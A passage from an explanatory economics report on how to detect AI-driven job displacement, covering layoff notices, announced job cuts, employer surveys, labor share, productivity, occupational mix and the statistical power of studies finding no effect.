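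The share of laid-off workers who file also changes over time. Krolikowski and Lunsford note that it rose during the 2008–09 recession, and that delays, duplicate claims and fraud made the figures less accurate during the pandemic. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new claims averaged 195,000 a week in early November, or about 850,000 a month, while employers laid off 1.6 million people in September. That is roughly one claim for every two layoffs. If the share who file fell from 50% to 45%, claims would fall by a tenth with no change in layoffs.

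AI might lower the share of unemployed people who claim benefits if it displaces well-paid office workers. These workers often receive severance pay, which delays benefits in some states, and the benefits replace only a small part of their salaries.

### Asking for the reason on the form

In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask employers about automation on their layoff notices. The form has a checkbox to indicate that "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. New York's layoff law covers smaller employers than the federal one. It applies to employers with at least 50 full-time employees and to layoffs of as few as 25 people, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers.

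Over nearly a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 layoff notices affecting almost 28,300 workers, and none of them blamed AI, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*.

National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that the result could mean either that AI was not causing mass layoffs in New York or that employers were not reporting it. The state added the question without amending the law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure whether their software counts as "automation", or whether to tick the box when AI was only one of several reasons.

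Other governments are trying versions of the same idea:

- **Connecticut** has required employers since October 2026 to disclose on layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change.
- **California** will require a similar disclosure from July 2027, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the size thresholds and penalties unchanged, so small layoffs will still be missing.
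- **New York's** legislature passed a broader bill in June 2026. Businesses with more than 50 employees would report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its supporters were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August.

U.S. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. The bill would require businesses and federal agencies to report layoffs resulting from AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that three House members introduced a version in June 2026. Neither chamber had passed it by early December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January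 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The Challenger counts

Companies are much more willing to mention AI when they announce job cuts to the public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, adds up the cuts that US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. The totals for January to November come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the AI figures from Giella:

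| Announced job cuts, January–November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed on AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| All other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| AI share | 4.7% | 20.6% |

Cuts blamed on AI rose by 160%. AI's share of all cuts rose even faster, but only because cuts for other reasons halved. About half of that drop came from government, which had announced unusually large cuts in 2025. If total cuts in 2026 had matched the 2025 total, AI's share would have been 12%.

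The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. In March, AI was the most common reason given, at 15,341 cuts, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. In November, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to the Chinese financial portal 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That puts the October figure at about 1,300 at most.

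One company may explain most of November's jump. Procter & Gamble, based in Ohio, said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. In the same month, announced cuts reached 16,807 in consumer products, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and 15,790 in Ohio, up from 1,380. The Challenger count records such a plan in the month of the announcement, although the jobs may disappear over several years and partly through retirements. Counting cuts at the announcement can give a long lead time, but companies also change their plans.

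Employers blame AI for few job cuts compared with ordinary turnover. If they laid off 1.6 million people every month from January to November, as they did in September, the cuts blamed on AI would equal about 0.8% of all layoffs in that period.

### Why employers might get the cause wrong

An employer can gain by exaggerating AI's role in layoffs, because investors may welcome cuts that make a company look innovative and dislike cuts that suggest falling sales or earlier overhiring. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) notes that critics call such exaggeration "AI-washing". It also lists reasons to play AI down, such as avoiding opposition from employees and proposals to tax the technology.

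The same company can link layoffs to AI and later deny that AI is replacing workers. In early 2024 the chief executive of the delivery company UPS said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make its largest-ever layoffs possible. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers (Fortune, 2024). Employers may also find it easier to predict job losses from AI in general than to blame AI for a particular layoff. Amazon's chief executive wrote in 2025 that he expected generative AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years, according to the New York City Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated*.

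These incentives probably explain much of the difference between New York's notices and the Challenger counts. At the 2025 Challenger rate of 4.7%, employers would have attributed about 1,300 of the 28,300 job losses on New York's notices to AI. The actual figure was zero, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 162 employers had a 1-in-20 probability of ticking the box, the probability that none would tick it is about 1 in 4,000. New York's mix of industries may differ from the country's, but employers also have little to gain from admitting automation on a legal form that their workers can read.

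Executives may find it more or less fashionable to mention AI from one year to the next, so even a 160% rise could partly reflect a change in how companies explain layoffs. Analysts could still learn something from the trend if the incentives to mention AI stayed the same.

Even honest employers often cannot tell what caused a layoff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asked employers the reason for each mass layoff, and from 2004 to 2011 they attributed an average of 11,000 job losses a year to moving work abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service, later studies associated Chinese imports with the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year over the same period.

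The two figures measure slightly different things. The first covers only mass layoffs in which the employer moved the work. The second includes small layoffs and jobs that employers never refilled, and it is uncertain, like any national total based on import exposure. But that difference explains much of why the question failed. A furniture maker that lost its customers to Chinese rivals had not moved any work abroad, so it would have blamed weak demand.

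AI could create the same blind spot. If a translation agency's clients start using chatbots, the agency may lay off half its translators without using any AI itself. It could truthfully leave New York's box empty and give "economic circumstances" as the reason.

### Surveys of employers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the answers are confidential and most surveys include companies that have not laid anyone off. The Census Bureau runs its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks, and since 2025 it has asked businesses whether they use generative AI and whether AI is raising or lowering their total employment.

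Census research from late 2025 and early 2026 found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. The figure was 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms were more likely to use AI. Only 2% reported that AI had reduced their number of jobs. If those were mostly large firms, they could employ much more than 2% of workers.

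The New York Fed has asked businesses in its region about AI every August since 2024. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports the 2026 results, which the table compares with the 2025 results. TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* is the source of the 2025 figure on extra hiring.

| Service firms in the New York region | August 2025 | August 2026 |
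|---|---|---|
| Used AI in the past six months | 40% | 61% |
| *Of those using AI:* | | |
| Laid off workers because of it | 1% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers because of it | 12% | 15% |
| Hired more workers because of it | 11% | 13% |

Half of manufacturers also used AI in 2026, and none reported layoffs because of it. Retraining was much more common than layoffs. Just over a third of service firms that used AI reported retraining workers.

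The low level of layoffs in these results is reassuring, but the trend is less so. The layoff figures cover only firms that use AI, and that group has grown. As a share of all service firms, those reporting AI layoffs rose from 0.4% in 2025 (1% of the 40% using AI) to 2.4% (4% of the 61% using AI). The size of the increase is uncertain because the 2025 figure is so small, but a rise would be expected before wider displacement.

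The percentages also count firms, not people. If 15 firms each hire 20 fewer workers because of AI and 13 firms each hire two more, the percentages are nearly equal, but total hiring falls by 274. An employer that says it hired fewer people because of AI is also estimating how many it would have hired without AI, which it cannot observe.

Employers' predictions have been poor. In August 2025, 13% of AI-using service firms expected AI to lead to layoffs within six months. About as many had expected this a year earlier, but only 1% reported any AI-related layoffs in the 2025 survey, according to Quartz's *Fed finds AI isn’t rapidly replacing jobs yet*. The comparison is inexact because each survey asks about the previous six months and so misses half the year. Still, an analyst who had treated the 2024 answers as a forecast would probably have raised a false alarm.

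Other regional Feds ask different questions, so their answers are hard to compare. In a Dallas Fed survey, 10% of executives said AI had reduced their need for workers, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025). This does not contradict the New York results, because a firm can need fewer workers without laying anyone off. In its autumn 2026 survey of employment conditions, the Cleveland Fed asked for the first time how AI affects employment and hiring (Isler, 2026, *SORCE Insights*).

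The Census survey has low response rates, so its results can shift when a different mix of firms replies. Its main advantage is that the bureau can link the answers to the same firms' employment records. Researchers can then check, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark, whether firms that adopt AI shrink, without relying on employers' opinions about the cause.

### A year without a layoff wave

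Lichtenberg reports that the four-week average of new benefit claims was the lowest on record by early November 2026, and that the layoff rate was only 1% of payrolls in September. Many people had expected AI to cause a wave of layoffs that year.

This is strong evidence against a large and sudden wave of layoffs. Claims would have risen within weeks, even if only half of the affected workers had filed, and many large employers would have had to give about two months' notice. Employers could not plausibly have hidden such a wave by being dishonest about AI, because claims rise whether or not employers identify a cause.

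Smaller losses can be hard to see in total benefit claims. If employers had carried out all 142,393 of the cuts they blamed on AI, and everyone affected had claimed benefits, claims would have been about 3,000 a week higher. In the first week of November alone, they rose by 9,000. Total layoffs can also stay low while those caused by AI increase, because other layoffs can fall at the same time. In the Challenger figures, cuts for other reasons fell by more than six times as much as cuts blamed on AI rose.

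They are also compatible with rising unemployment in the industries most exposed to AI, if people there take longer to find work. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes what appears to be a Goldman Sachs analysis in which unemployment tends to be higher in professional industries more exposed to AI, even outside technology.

Goldman's economists expect employers to keep hiring and firing few people for about another year, after which AI displacement would start to have a larger effect. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that the transition to AI could displace up to 9% of workers. He argues that automation does little harm to workers in a healthy economy but much more in a downturn. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover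 afterwards.

Skeptics think large-scale job displacement may never happen. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", and Narayanan expects people to spend a growing share of their work on checking and supervision as AI does more of the core tasks. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that managers keep employees for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame when things go wrong.

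Both views predict few layoffs in a growing economy, so the low number of layoffs in 2026 does not show which is right. They differ more about what would happen in a recession, but that is also when employers' explanations would be least useful. Employers already cited market and economic conditions for about a third of the cuts announced in November 2026, more than any other reason. In a recession, a company that had lost a fifth of its orders could easily explain layoffs without mentioning that AI would let it manage without those workers afterwards. Benefit claims would surge in every industry at once. Analysts might have to wait for the recovery to see whether the jobs came back, and by then many of the people who lost them could have been out of work for a year or more.

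## What would wages, productivity and the mix of occupations add?

If AI replaced workers on a large scale, the effects would eventually appear in statistics that do not depend on employers' explanations or benefit claims. Companies would produce more per hour of human work, pay would make up a smaller share of the income from that output, and workers would leave the occupations that AI had taken over. Economists have tracked all three for decades, so they have a long record of how each behaves without AI.

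### Labor's share and output per hour

Labor's share is the part of the value of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Labor productivity is the quantity of output per hour worked:

labor share = (hourly pay × hours) ÷ (price × output), or *s* = *wH* ÷ *PY*

productivity = output ÷ hours, or *q* = *Y* ÷ *H*

Together they give *s* = *w* ÷ *Pq*. For small changes, this becomes the rule that the economist Jared Bernstein uses in econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*:

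% change in labor share ≈ % change in hourly pay − % change in prices − % change in productivity

If a company's 100 workers earn $60 each and together produce goods worth $10,000, its labor share is 60%. If AI replaces ten of them while total output and the others' pay stay the same, the labor share falls to 54% and output per worker rises by 11%.

Neither figure shows what happened to the ten workers. If they all find jobs elsewhere that pay $60 and produce $100 of output each, the combined labor share is 54.5%, almost as low, even though nobody is out of work. If instead all ten stay unemployed and competitors force the company to cut its prices by 10%, the labor share returns to 60%.

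The US labor share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The table uses the bureau's business-sector figures to show what drove the latest fall, and its last row applies the rule above.

| Change | 2024 | 2025 | Year to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | +5.4% | +4.5% | +3.5% |
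| Prices | +2.0% | +2.4% | +4.7% |
| Productivity | +3.0% | +2.2% | +2.1% |
| Implied change in labor share | +0.4% | −0.1% | −3.3% |

Productivity grew fastest in 2024, when labor's share of income rose slightly. The share dropped when inflation roughly doubled and pay did not keep up. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Gregory Daco of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who blames oil for the inflation. Slower pay growth accounts for about a third of the difference between 2025 and the latest year, and weak demand for workers could be part of the reason pay growth slowed. But if AI replacing labor had caused the share to fall, productivity growth should have sped up, and it did not.

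The longer decline also started too early for AI to explain it. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) describes a speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that labor's share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Bernstein cites Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the decline to business owners who changed their companies' legal form to save tax, so that their labor income was recorded as profits.

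The AI boom could also lower labor's share of income without replacing any workers, because selling chips and cloud computing is very profitable. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics and by 270% in the information industry (Baker 2026, *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*). They also rose by 590% in fossil fuels, so AI is far from the only source of profit growth.

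Analysts should also keep to one definition of the labor share. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employee compensation was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that the year is on track to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929. That measure covers the whole economy, while the 52.8% figure covers only nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their own labor.

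Productivity growth looks good but not extraordinary. It averaged 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle and equal to the average since 1947. Productivity rose at an annualized 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but the increase over the full year was again 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Quarterly rates vary too much to be a warning on their own. In the business sector, they ranged from −1.0% to 5.2% in 2025.

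Companies have been raising output with almost no increase in hours. Early effects of AI are one possible cause listed by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site, along with greater efficiency and better allocation of workers. Daco thinks the productivity gains largely predate the AI boom and credits older automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring. Slow population growth also limits growth in total hours, whatever technology employers use, because the labor force barely grows.

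### Late figures and revisions

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes productivity figures about five weeks after a quarter ends, so a job that AI replaces in July first affects them in November. The 2025 government shutdown delayed that year's third-quarter figures by two months, according to The Productivity Institute, a British research organization.

Revisions can be as large as the changes analysts are looking for. The bureau first put productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8%, then cut it to 0.3% in June (Quartz, 2026), and had restored it to 0.8% by September. The estimated labor share for the same quarter fell from 54.1% in the first estimate (Indeed Hiring Lab) to 53.7% in June (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

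Productivity isn't fully independent of the job counts either, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics takes most of its data on hours from the payroll survey. In early 2026 the bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked for much of 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised productivity growth. If the payroll survey overcounted jobs while AI was displacing people, the effect would initially be missing from the productivity figures as well.

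### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) combines 12 economy-wide indicators, none of which counts jobs, in a "Transformation Tracker". The tracker is designed to detect signs of explosive growth, in which machines do so much of the work that a shortage of labor no longer limits output. The lab uses three of the six tests for such growth that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021, including faster productivity growth and a rising capital share (the part of income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers). It adds other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation.

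As of May 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no evidence of transformation in seven indicators, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. In the July update, the counts were six, four and two. Overall, the lab finds no decisive evidence.

The two "strong" results depend on how the lab classifies an indicator:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997.
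2. It simulates many possible values for the years after 2019, assuming that the trend stopped in 2010 and the indicator then fluctuated around its 2010 level.
3. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulated values. A result at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th is mild evidence.

A series that was already rising can pass this test without speeding up. Suppose the capital share rises by 0.2 percentage points every year, and 95% of the simulated values are less than 1.5 points above the 2010 level. By 2020 the actual share is two points above that level. The rule would class this rise as strong evidence almost three years before ChatGPT's release, although the trend had not changed.

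The lab chose this deliberately so that a persistent trend would count as evidence. That is reasonable for its question, since a long, steady rise could bring an economy to the point where capital does most of the work. But an early warning of displacement needs a recent change. The lab's notes describe both "strong" indicators, the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets, as continuing their historical upward trends. If the lab compared them with those trends instead of a flat line, both ratings would probably drop to no evidence.

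Some of the mild results could be chance. About a fifth of indicators that had only fluctuated around their 2010 level would reach the 80th percentile, because of how percentiles are defined. That would be two of the ten indicators other than the two strong ones. Three of the ten reached it in May and four in July.

Real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation) are the most forward-looking of the 12. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so rates would have to rise to attract their savings, and this would show up in bond markets before any jobs disappeared. The lab rates the current level as mild evidence. But heavy government borrowing also raises interest rates, and investors can expect AI to make the economy grow quickly without expecting it to put people out of work.

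### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, measures how quickly employment moves between occupations. Its dissimilarity index compares each occupation's share of employment with its share at a starting date:

index = half the sum over occupations of the absolute change in share, or *D* = ½ Σ |*sᵢ* now − *sᵢ* at the start|

If four of 100 workers move from office jobs to care jobs, the office share falls by four points and the care share rises by four. The changes add up to eight points, and half of that is four, the percentage of workers who moved. The table compares this with two other ways those four office jobs could disappear.

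| | Start | Four office workers move to care jobs | Four office workers stop working | Every occupation shrinks by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 40 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Care workers | 30 | 34 | 30 | 27 |
| Tradespeople | 30 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Total employed | 100 | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| Index | | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The index rises most when everyone who loses an office job finds another kind of work, and less if they leave the labor force. It stays at zero if job losses are evenly spread. Slow hiring also has little effect on it. The shortfall of young workers in ADP's payroll records amounts to about 0.9% of jobs in the sample, which would move the index by less than one point.

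*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025), by Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues, compares changes in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release with changes during earlier waves of technology, including personal computers and the internet. They found that the mix was changing faster than in the past, but that "it is not a large difference and predates the widespread introduction of AI", as Datamation quotes them. Their summary for Brookings describes a broadly stable labor market in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab's separate comparison of employment by AI exposure also found little effect.

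This is good evidence that AI had not moved large numbers of people between occupations by the summer of 2025, but much weaker evidence about people who had left work or never started working. The blogger Dave Friedman objects that such tools cannot detect how AI is changing work. He is right that the index misses changes in tasks within an occupation, but those changes are not displacement if the job still exists.

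Sampling error also always pushes the index up, because the index counts every change as positive and so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out. If 47,000 workers answered the CPS each month and were spread evenly over 500 occupations, comparing two months with the same true mix would give an index of almost six points by chance. Grouping workers into broader occupations and pooling several months of data reduce this noise. But the CPS response rate has fallen since the early 2010s, which adds noise and could make the mix seem to change faster recently than in earlier periods.

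### Why pay can rise when jobs disappear

Average pay in an occupation depends on who is still working in it:

average pay = sum over groups of (group's share of workers × group's pay)

Suppose an occupation has 20 juniors earning $60,000 and 80 seniors earning $100,000, for an average of $92,000. If employers stop replacing juniors and only 10 juniors remain, the average rises 3.9%, to about $95,600, although nobody has had a raise. In the most exposed occupations, employment has fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 and grown among experienced ones, so this change in the mix of workers has probably pushed up average pay there too.

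In an extreme case during the pandemic, US unit labor costs, which are hourly pay divided by productivity, rose at an annualized rate of 8.5% in the second quarter of 2020 and fell at 8.9% in the third. investingLive's *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected* (2020) attributes the reversal to the return of low-paid workers who had lost hours in the lockdowns. Their absence had made average pay look higher.

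Holding the mix of workers constant removes the bias. In the example, pay growth within each group is zero, which is the correct answer. Analysts can also follow the same people over time, or use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Employment Cost Index, which tracks pay for a largely fixed set of jobs but is published only for broad groups of occupations.

Pay could also fall before employment does. If AI let less experienced people do an accountant's work, or if more accountants competed for each opening, employers could offer new hires less. Companies seldom cut the pay of existing staff, so offers to new hires would probably fall first, while the number of accountants stayed the same. An analyst who looked only at average pay for the occupation might miss the decline for a year or more.

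Even a correct measure of pay is ambiguous. Accountants' pay could rise because AI makes them more productive, or because it takes over the simpler tasks and leaves fewer, better-paid specialists, so rising pay would not show that jobs were safe. Falling pay offers in exposed occupations would be a reason to look closer, especially if job finding there was also slowing.

### What could warn and what could only confirm

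Of these measures, only pay offers to new hires, adjusted for experience, seem to have a real chance of warning of displacement. They appear in job advertisements, which are available within days and name the occupation. But many advertisements list no pay or a wide range, and no one has yet shown that pay offers fall before jobs disappear because of AI.

Labor's share of income began to fall in 2001, about a decade before most economists recognized the local damage from Chinese imports. But the decline was a useful warning only to people who already knew to look for that damage. A national ratio could not show that the damage was in places like furniture towns, and tax changes were also pushing the ratio down at the time.

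Labor's share and productivity are therefore better for confirming displacement, and mainly for judging its scale. If exposed occupations were losing workers while national productivity grew at its usual 2%, the cause would probably be either AI displacement limited to part of the economy or something other than AI. Large-scale replacement would become much more credible if productivity accelerated for several years, especially in industries that use AI heavily, while pay lagged behind and inflation was normal. The occupational mix could then help show whether displaced workers had moved into other jobs, but only alongside the employment-population ratio, because the occupational-mix index can stay low even when those workers have stopped working altogether.

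## How large would displacement have to be before the data showed it?

By late 2026, several research groups had compared workers in AI-exposed occupations with other workers and found no clear sign of extra unemployment or lost jobs. A null result like this is more reassuring when the comparison could have detected a small effect, but most of these comparisons could have missed hundreds of thousands of lost jobs.

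### Sampling error, confidence intervals and power

The CPS interviews only a sample of households, and a different sample would give slightly different answers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reliability of Current Population Survey estimates* defines sampling error as the part of an estimate's error that arises because samples differ by chance. The standard error measures how large it typically is. For a share *p* among *n* people chosen at random:

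standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If the survey reached 3,000 recent graduates over a summer and 7.3% of them were unemployed, the standard error would be about 0.5 percentage points under simple random sampling. Halving it would take four times as many graduates. The actual standard error would be somewhat larger because the CPS samples whole households, whose members tend to resemble each other.

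A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the 90% interval that the bureau generally uses extends 1.645. If statisticians drew many samples and calculated a 90% interval from each, about 90% of the intervals would contain the true value. A change is statistically significant when its interval excludes zero. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no change, but also with every other value in the interval.

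In September 2025, the unemployment rate rose from 4.3% to 4.4%, or by 0.12 points before rounding. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*, the rise had to be at least 0.21 points, or about 360,000 people, to be statistically significant. The confidence interval for the change ran from −0.09 to +0.33 points.

Between January 2024 and March 2026, the monthly change was significant at the 90% level only twice, in February and July 2024. Even if the true rate had never moved, two or three of the 25 monthly changes in that period would have looked significant by chance.

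Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. If the true rise is 0.21 points, the estimate will fall short of 0.21 about half the time, so the power is 50%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which for the monthly unemployment rate requires a rise of about 0.32 points, or 540,000 people.

### Exposed and unexposed workers

Pooling several years of interviews reduces the noise, but many things besides AI affect unemployment over that period. Researchers therefore compare the change in exposed occupations with the change in unexposed ones, as Fairlie and Wu did for graduates.

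If unemployment rises from 3.0% to 3.6% in exposed occupations and from 5.0% to 5.4% in unexposed ones, the estimated effect of AI is 0.2 points. The method assumes that without AI, unemployment would have risen by the same 0.4 points in both groups. The estimate also combines the sampling errors of four unemployment rates. If each rate has a standard error of 0.1 points, the estimate has a standard error of 0.2 points, so this effect would be indistinguishable from zero.

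The best-known null result for AI comes from Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* (2026), by the company's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. They used their combined exposure score to compare unemployment rates since 2016 between the most exposed quarter of workers, including programmers and customer service representatives, and the 30% whose tasks hardly appear in Claude conversations, such as cooks and bartenders. The rates came from the CPS, which records the last job of most unemployed people.

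After ChatGPT's release, unemployment rose slightly more in the exposed group than in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Massenkoff and McCrory then moved the cutoff for "exposed" from the top half of workers to the top 5%, looked only at workers aged 22 to 25, and replaced the survey answers with records of unemployment benefit claimants. None of these checks showed a clear effect.

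The assumption of equal changes is doubtful because the two groups are very different. Before ChatGPT, the exposed workers earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. During the pandemic, unemployment rose far more among the unexposed, who more often work in person. A shock that hurt cooks more than programmers could hide an effect of AI on programmers.

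Massenkoff and McCrory did find a possible effect on hiring. They matched CPS interviews from one month to the next and counted how many people aged 22 to 25 had started a new job. The share starting work in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month, while the share entering the most exposed ones fell by about half a percentage point, with the two diverging in 2024. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, job starts in exposed occupations were 14% lower than in 2022. (The first version of the chart had the two groups' labels reversed, and Anthropic corrected it three days later, according to TechInformed.)

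The 14% drop is only just statistically significant, and workers over 25 show no such drop. Some of the young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, found other work or gone back to school. Recording errors also affect job changes more than they affect totals. Still, the ADP payroll records, an entirely separate source, show a change in the same direction.

### What the one-point limit means

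Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could have detected a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point in the exposed group relative to the unexposed. They call this a ballpark figure. The US labor force is about 171 million people, so:

171 million × 0.25 × 0.01 ≈ 430,000 people

If 430,000 more people were unemployed, the national rate would be only 0.25 points higher, which over three years nobody would notice.

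The limit may be too pessimistic. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, repeated the comparison with data up to January 2026. They estimate a rise of 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.58. With that precision, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about half a point, or 220,000 people. But the same calculation for November 2015 to January 2019, before ChatGPT existed, gives a rise of 0.31 points, so a rise of 0.21 points is not evidence of displacement.

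The number of lost jobs could be much larger than the number of extra unemployed people. Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment because they expect most harmful displacement to include a period of job searching, but this measure excludes anyone who stops looking. If only 30% of lost employment appeared as unemployment, as in areas that competed with Chinese imports, 430,000 extra unemployed people would correspond to about 1.4 million lost jobs.

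Slow displacement is harder still to detect, because people don't stay unemployed indefinitely. In Meng and Chen's calculation, a quarter of the people who lose work become unemployed, and 45% of the unemployed leave unemployment each month, either for a job or to stop looking. Suppose AI eliminated 100,000 jobs a month in exposed occupations. Each month 25,000 people would become unemployed, and the number would level off when as many left:

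25,000 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 56,000 people

That is 0.13% of the exposed group. After three years, 3.6 million jobs would be gone and the unemployment comparison would show almost nothing. This is an extreme case. Many of those people would have found other jobs, and if AI made jobs harder to find, fewer people would leave unemployment each month, so more would be unemployed. A loss of this size, about 8% of the group's jobs, should show in employment counts.

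Averaging over the whole period since ChatGPT's release also hides recent changes. If the gap were zero for 32 months and then three points for the next six, the 38-month average would be under half a point. A month-by-month chart would show the jump sooner, but with more noise.

Sudden mass displacement would be obvious. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that if employers laid off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, unemployment would rise from 3% to 43% in their exposed group and from 4% to 13% nationally. Even a doubling of the exposed group's unemployment rate from 3% to 6%, a rise on the scale of the Great Recession for office workers, should be visible in their data.

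### Other null results

In *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, a report from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) divided workers into five groups by exposure to AI. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed.

They also tested whether the unemployment rate was missing displaced workers who had left the labor force or moved to less exposed occupations. The most exposed workers were the least likely to be outside the labor force a year later, and that share had been roughly flat since 2022. These workers were also not switching to less exposed occupations more often. The results fill part of the gap left by Massenkoff and McCrory, but the data end in early 2025, when AI was less capable and fewer firms used it.

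Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with five exposure scores. Three showed no relative rise in unemployment for the most exposed workers, while two showed rises of about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. They mostly looked for visible breaks in charts, which would reveal a large change but could easily miss a small one.

They also describe how AI could destroy jobs without harming the workers it affects most directly. For example, a firm might have one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. If AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks, the firm could give her some of the others' work and let one of them go. The worker who loses his job was not exposed to AI, so comparing exposed and unexposed workers would make it look as if exposure protects workers.

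The Yale Budget Lab's analysis of October 14, 2026, which covered a longer period, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found no clear link between the arrival of AI and changes in the mix of occupations.

Less than a month later, Kaymak reported that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. The studies use different exposure scores, groups and periods, so they do not directly contradict each other. A small effect would produce this kind of disagreement, because it would be close to the limit of what each study can detect, and some would find it while others missed it. The same disagreement would also appear if AI had no effect but office workers differed from everyone else in other ways.

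### How much displacement the null results allow

Meng and Chen tested how much displacement these comparisons can exclude. Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1% of their work hours in late 2024 and for as much as 6.3% by mid-2026. These workers reported saving between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. Employers might use the saved time to produce more or to employ fewer people. Meng and Chen's benchmark is "full conversion", the extreme case in which all the saved time becomes lower employment. That would be 2.3 to 3.6 million fewer jobs, out of total US employment of 163.6 million.

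Their model assumes that employment in an occupation falls in proportion to its use of AI:

change in log employment = −*q* × share of the occupation's work time done with AI

Workers save about 0.36 hours for each hour they use AI, so *q* is about 0.36 if employers turn all the saved time into job cuts. An occupation whose workers used AI for a tenth of their hours would then lose about 3.6% of its jobs, since a small change in log employment is nearly the same as a percentage change.

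Meng and Chen used CPS data to re-estimate two published comparisons, one by the Budget Lab and one by the economist Bharat Chandar. For each, they calculated the largest *q* consistent with the 95% interval.

| | Budget Lab comparison | Chandar comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Early 2022 to early 2026 | Late 2022 to early 2025 |
| Change in exposed employment relative to other employment | +1.3% | +0.6% |
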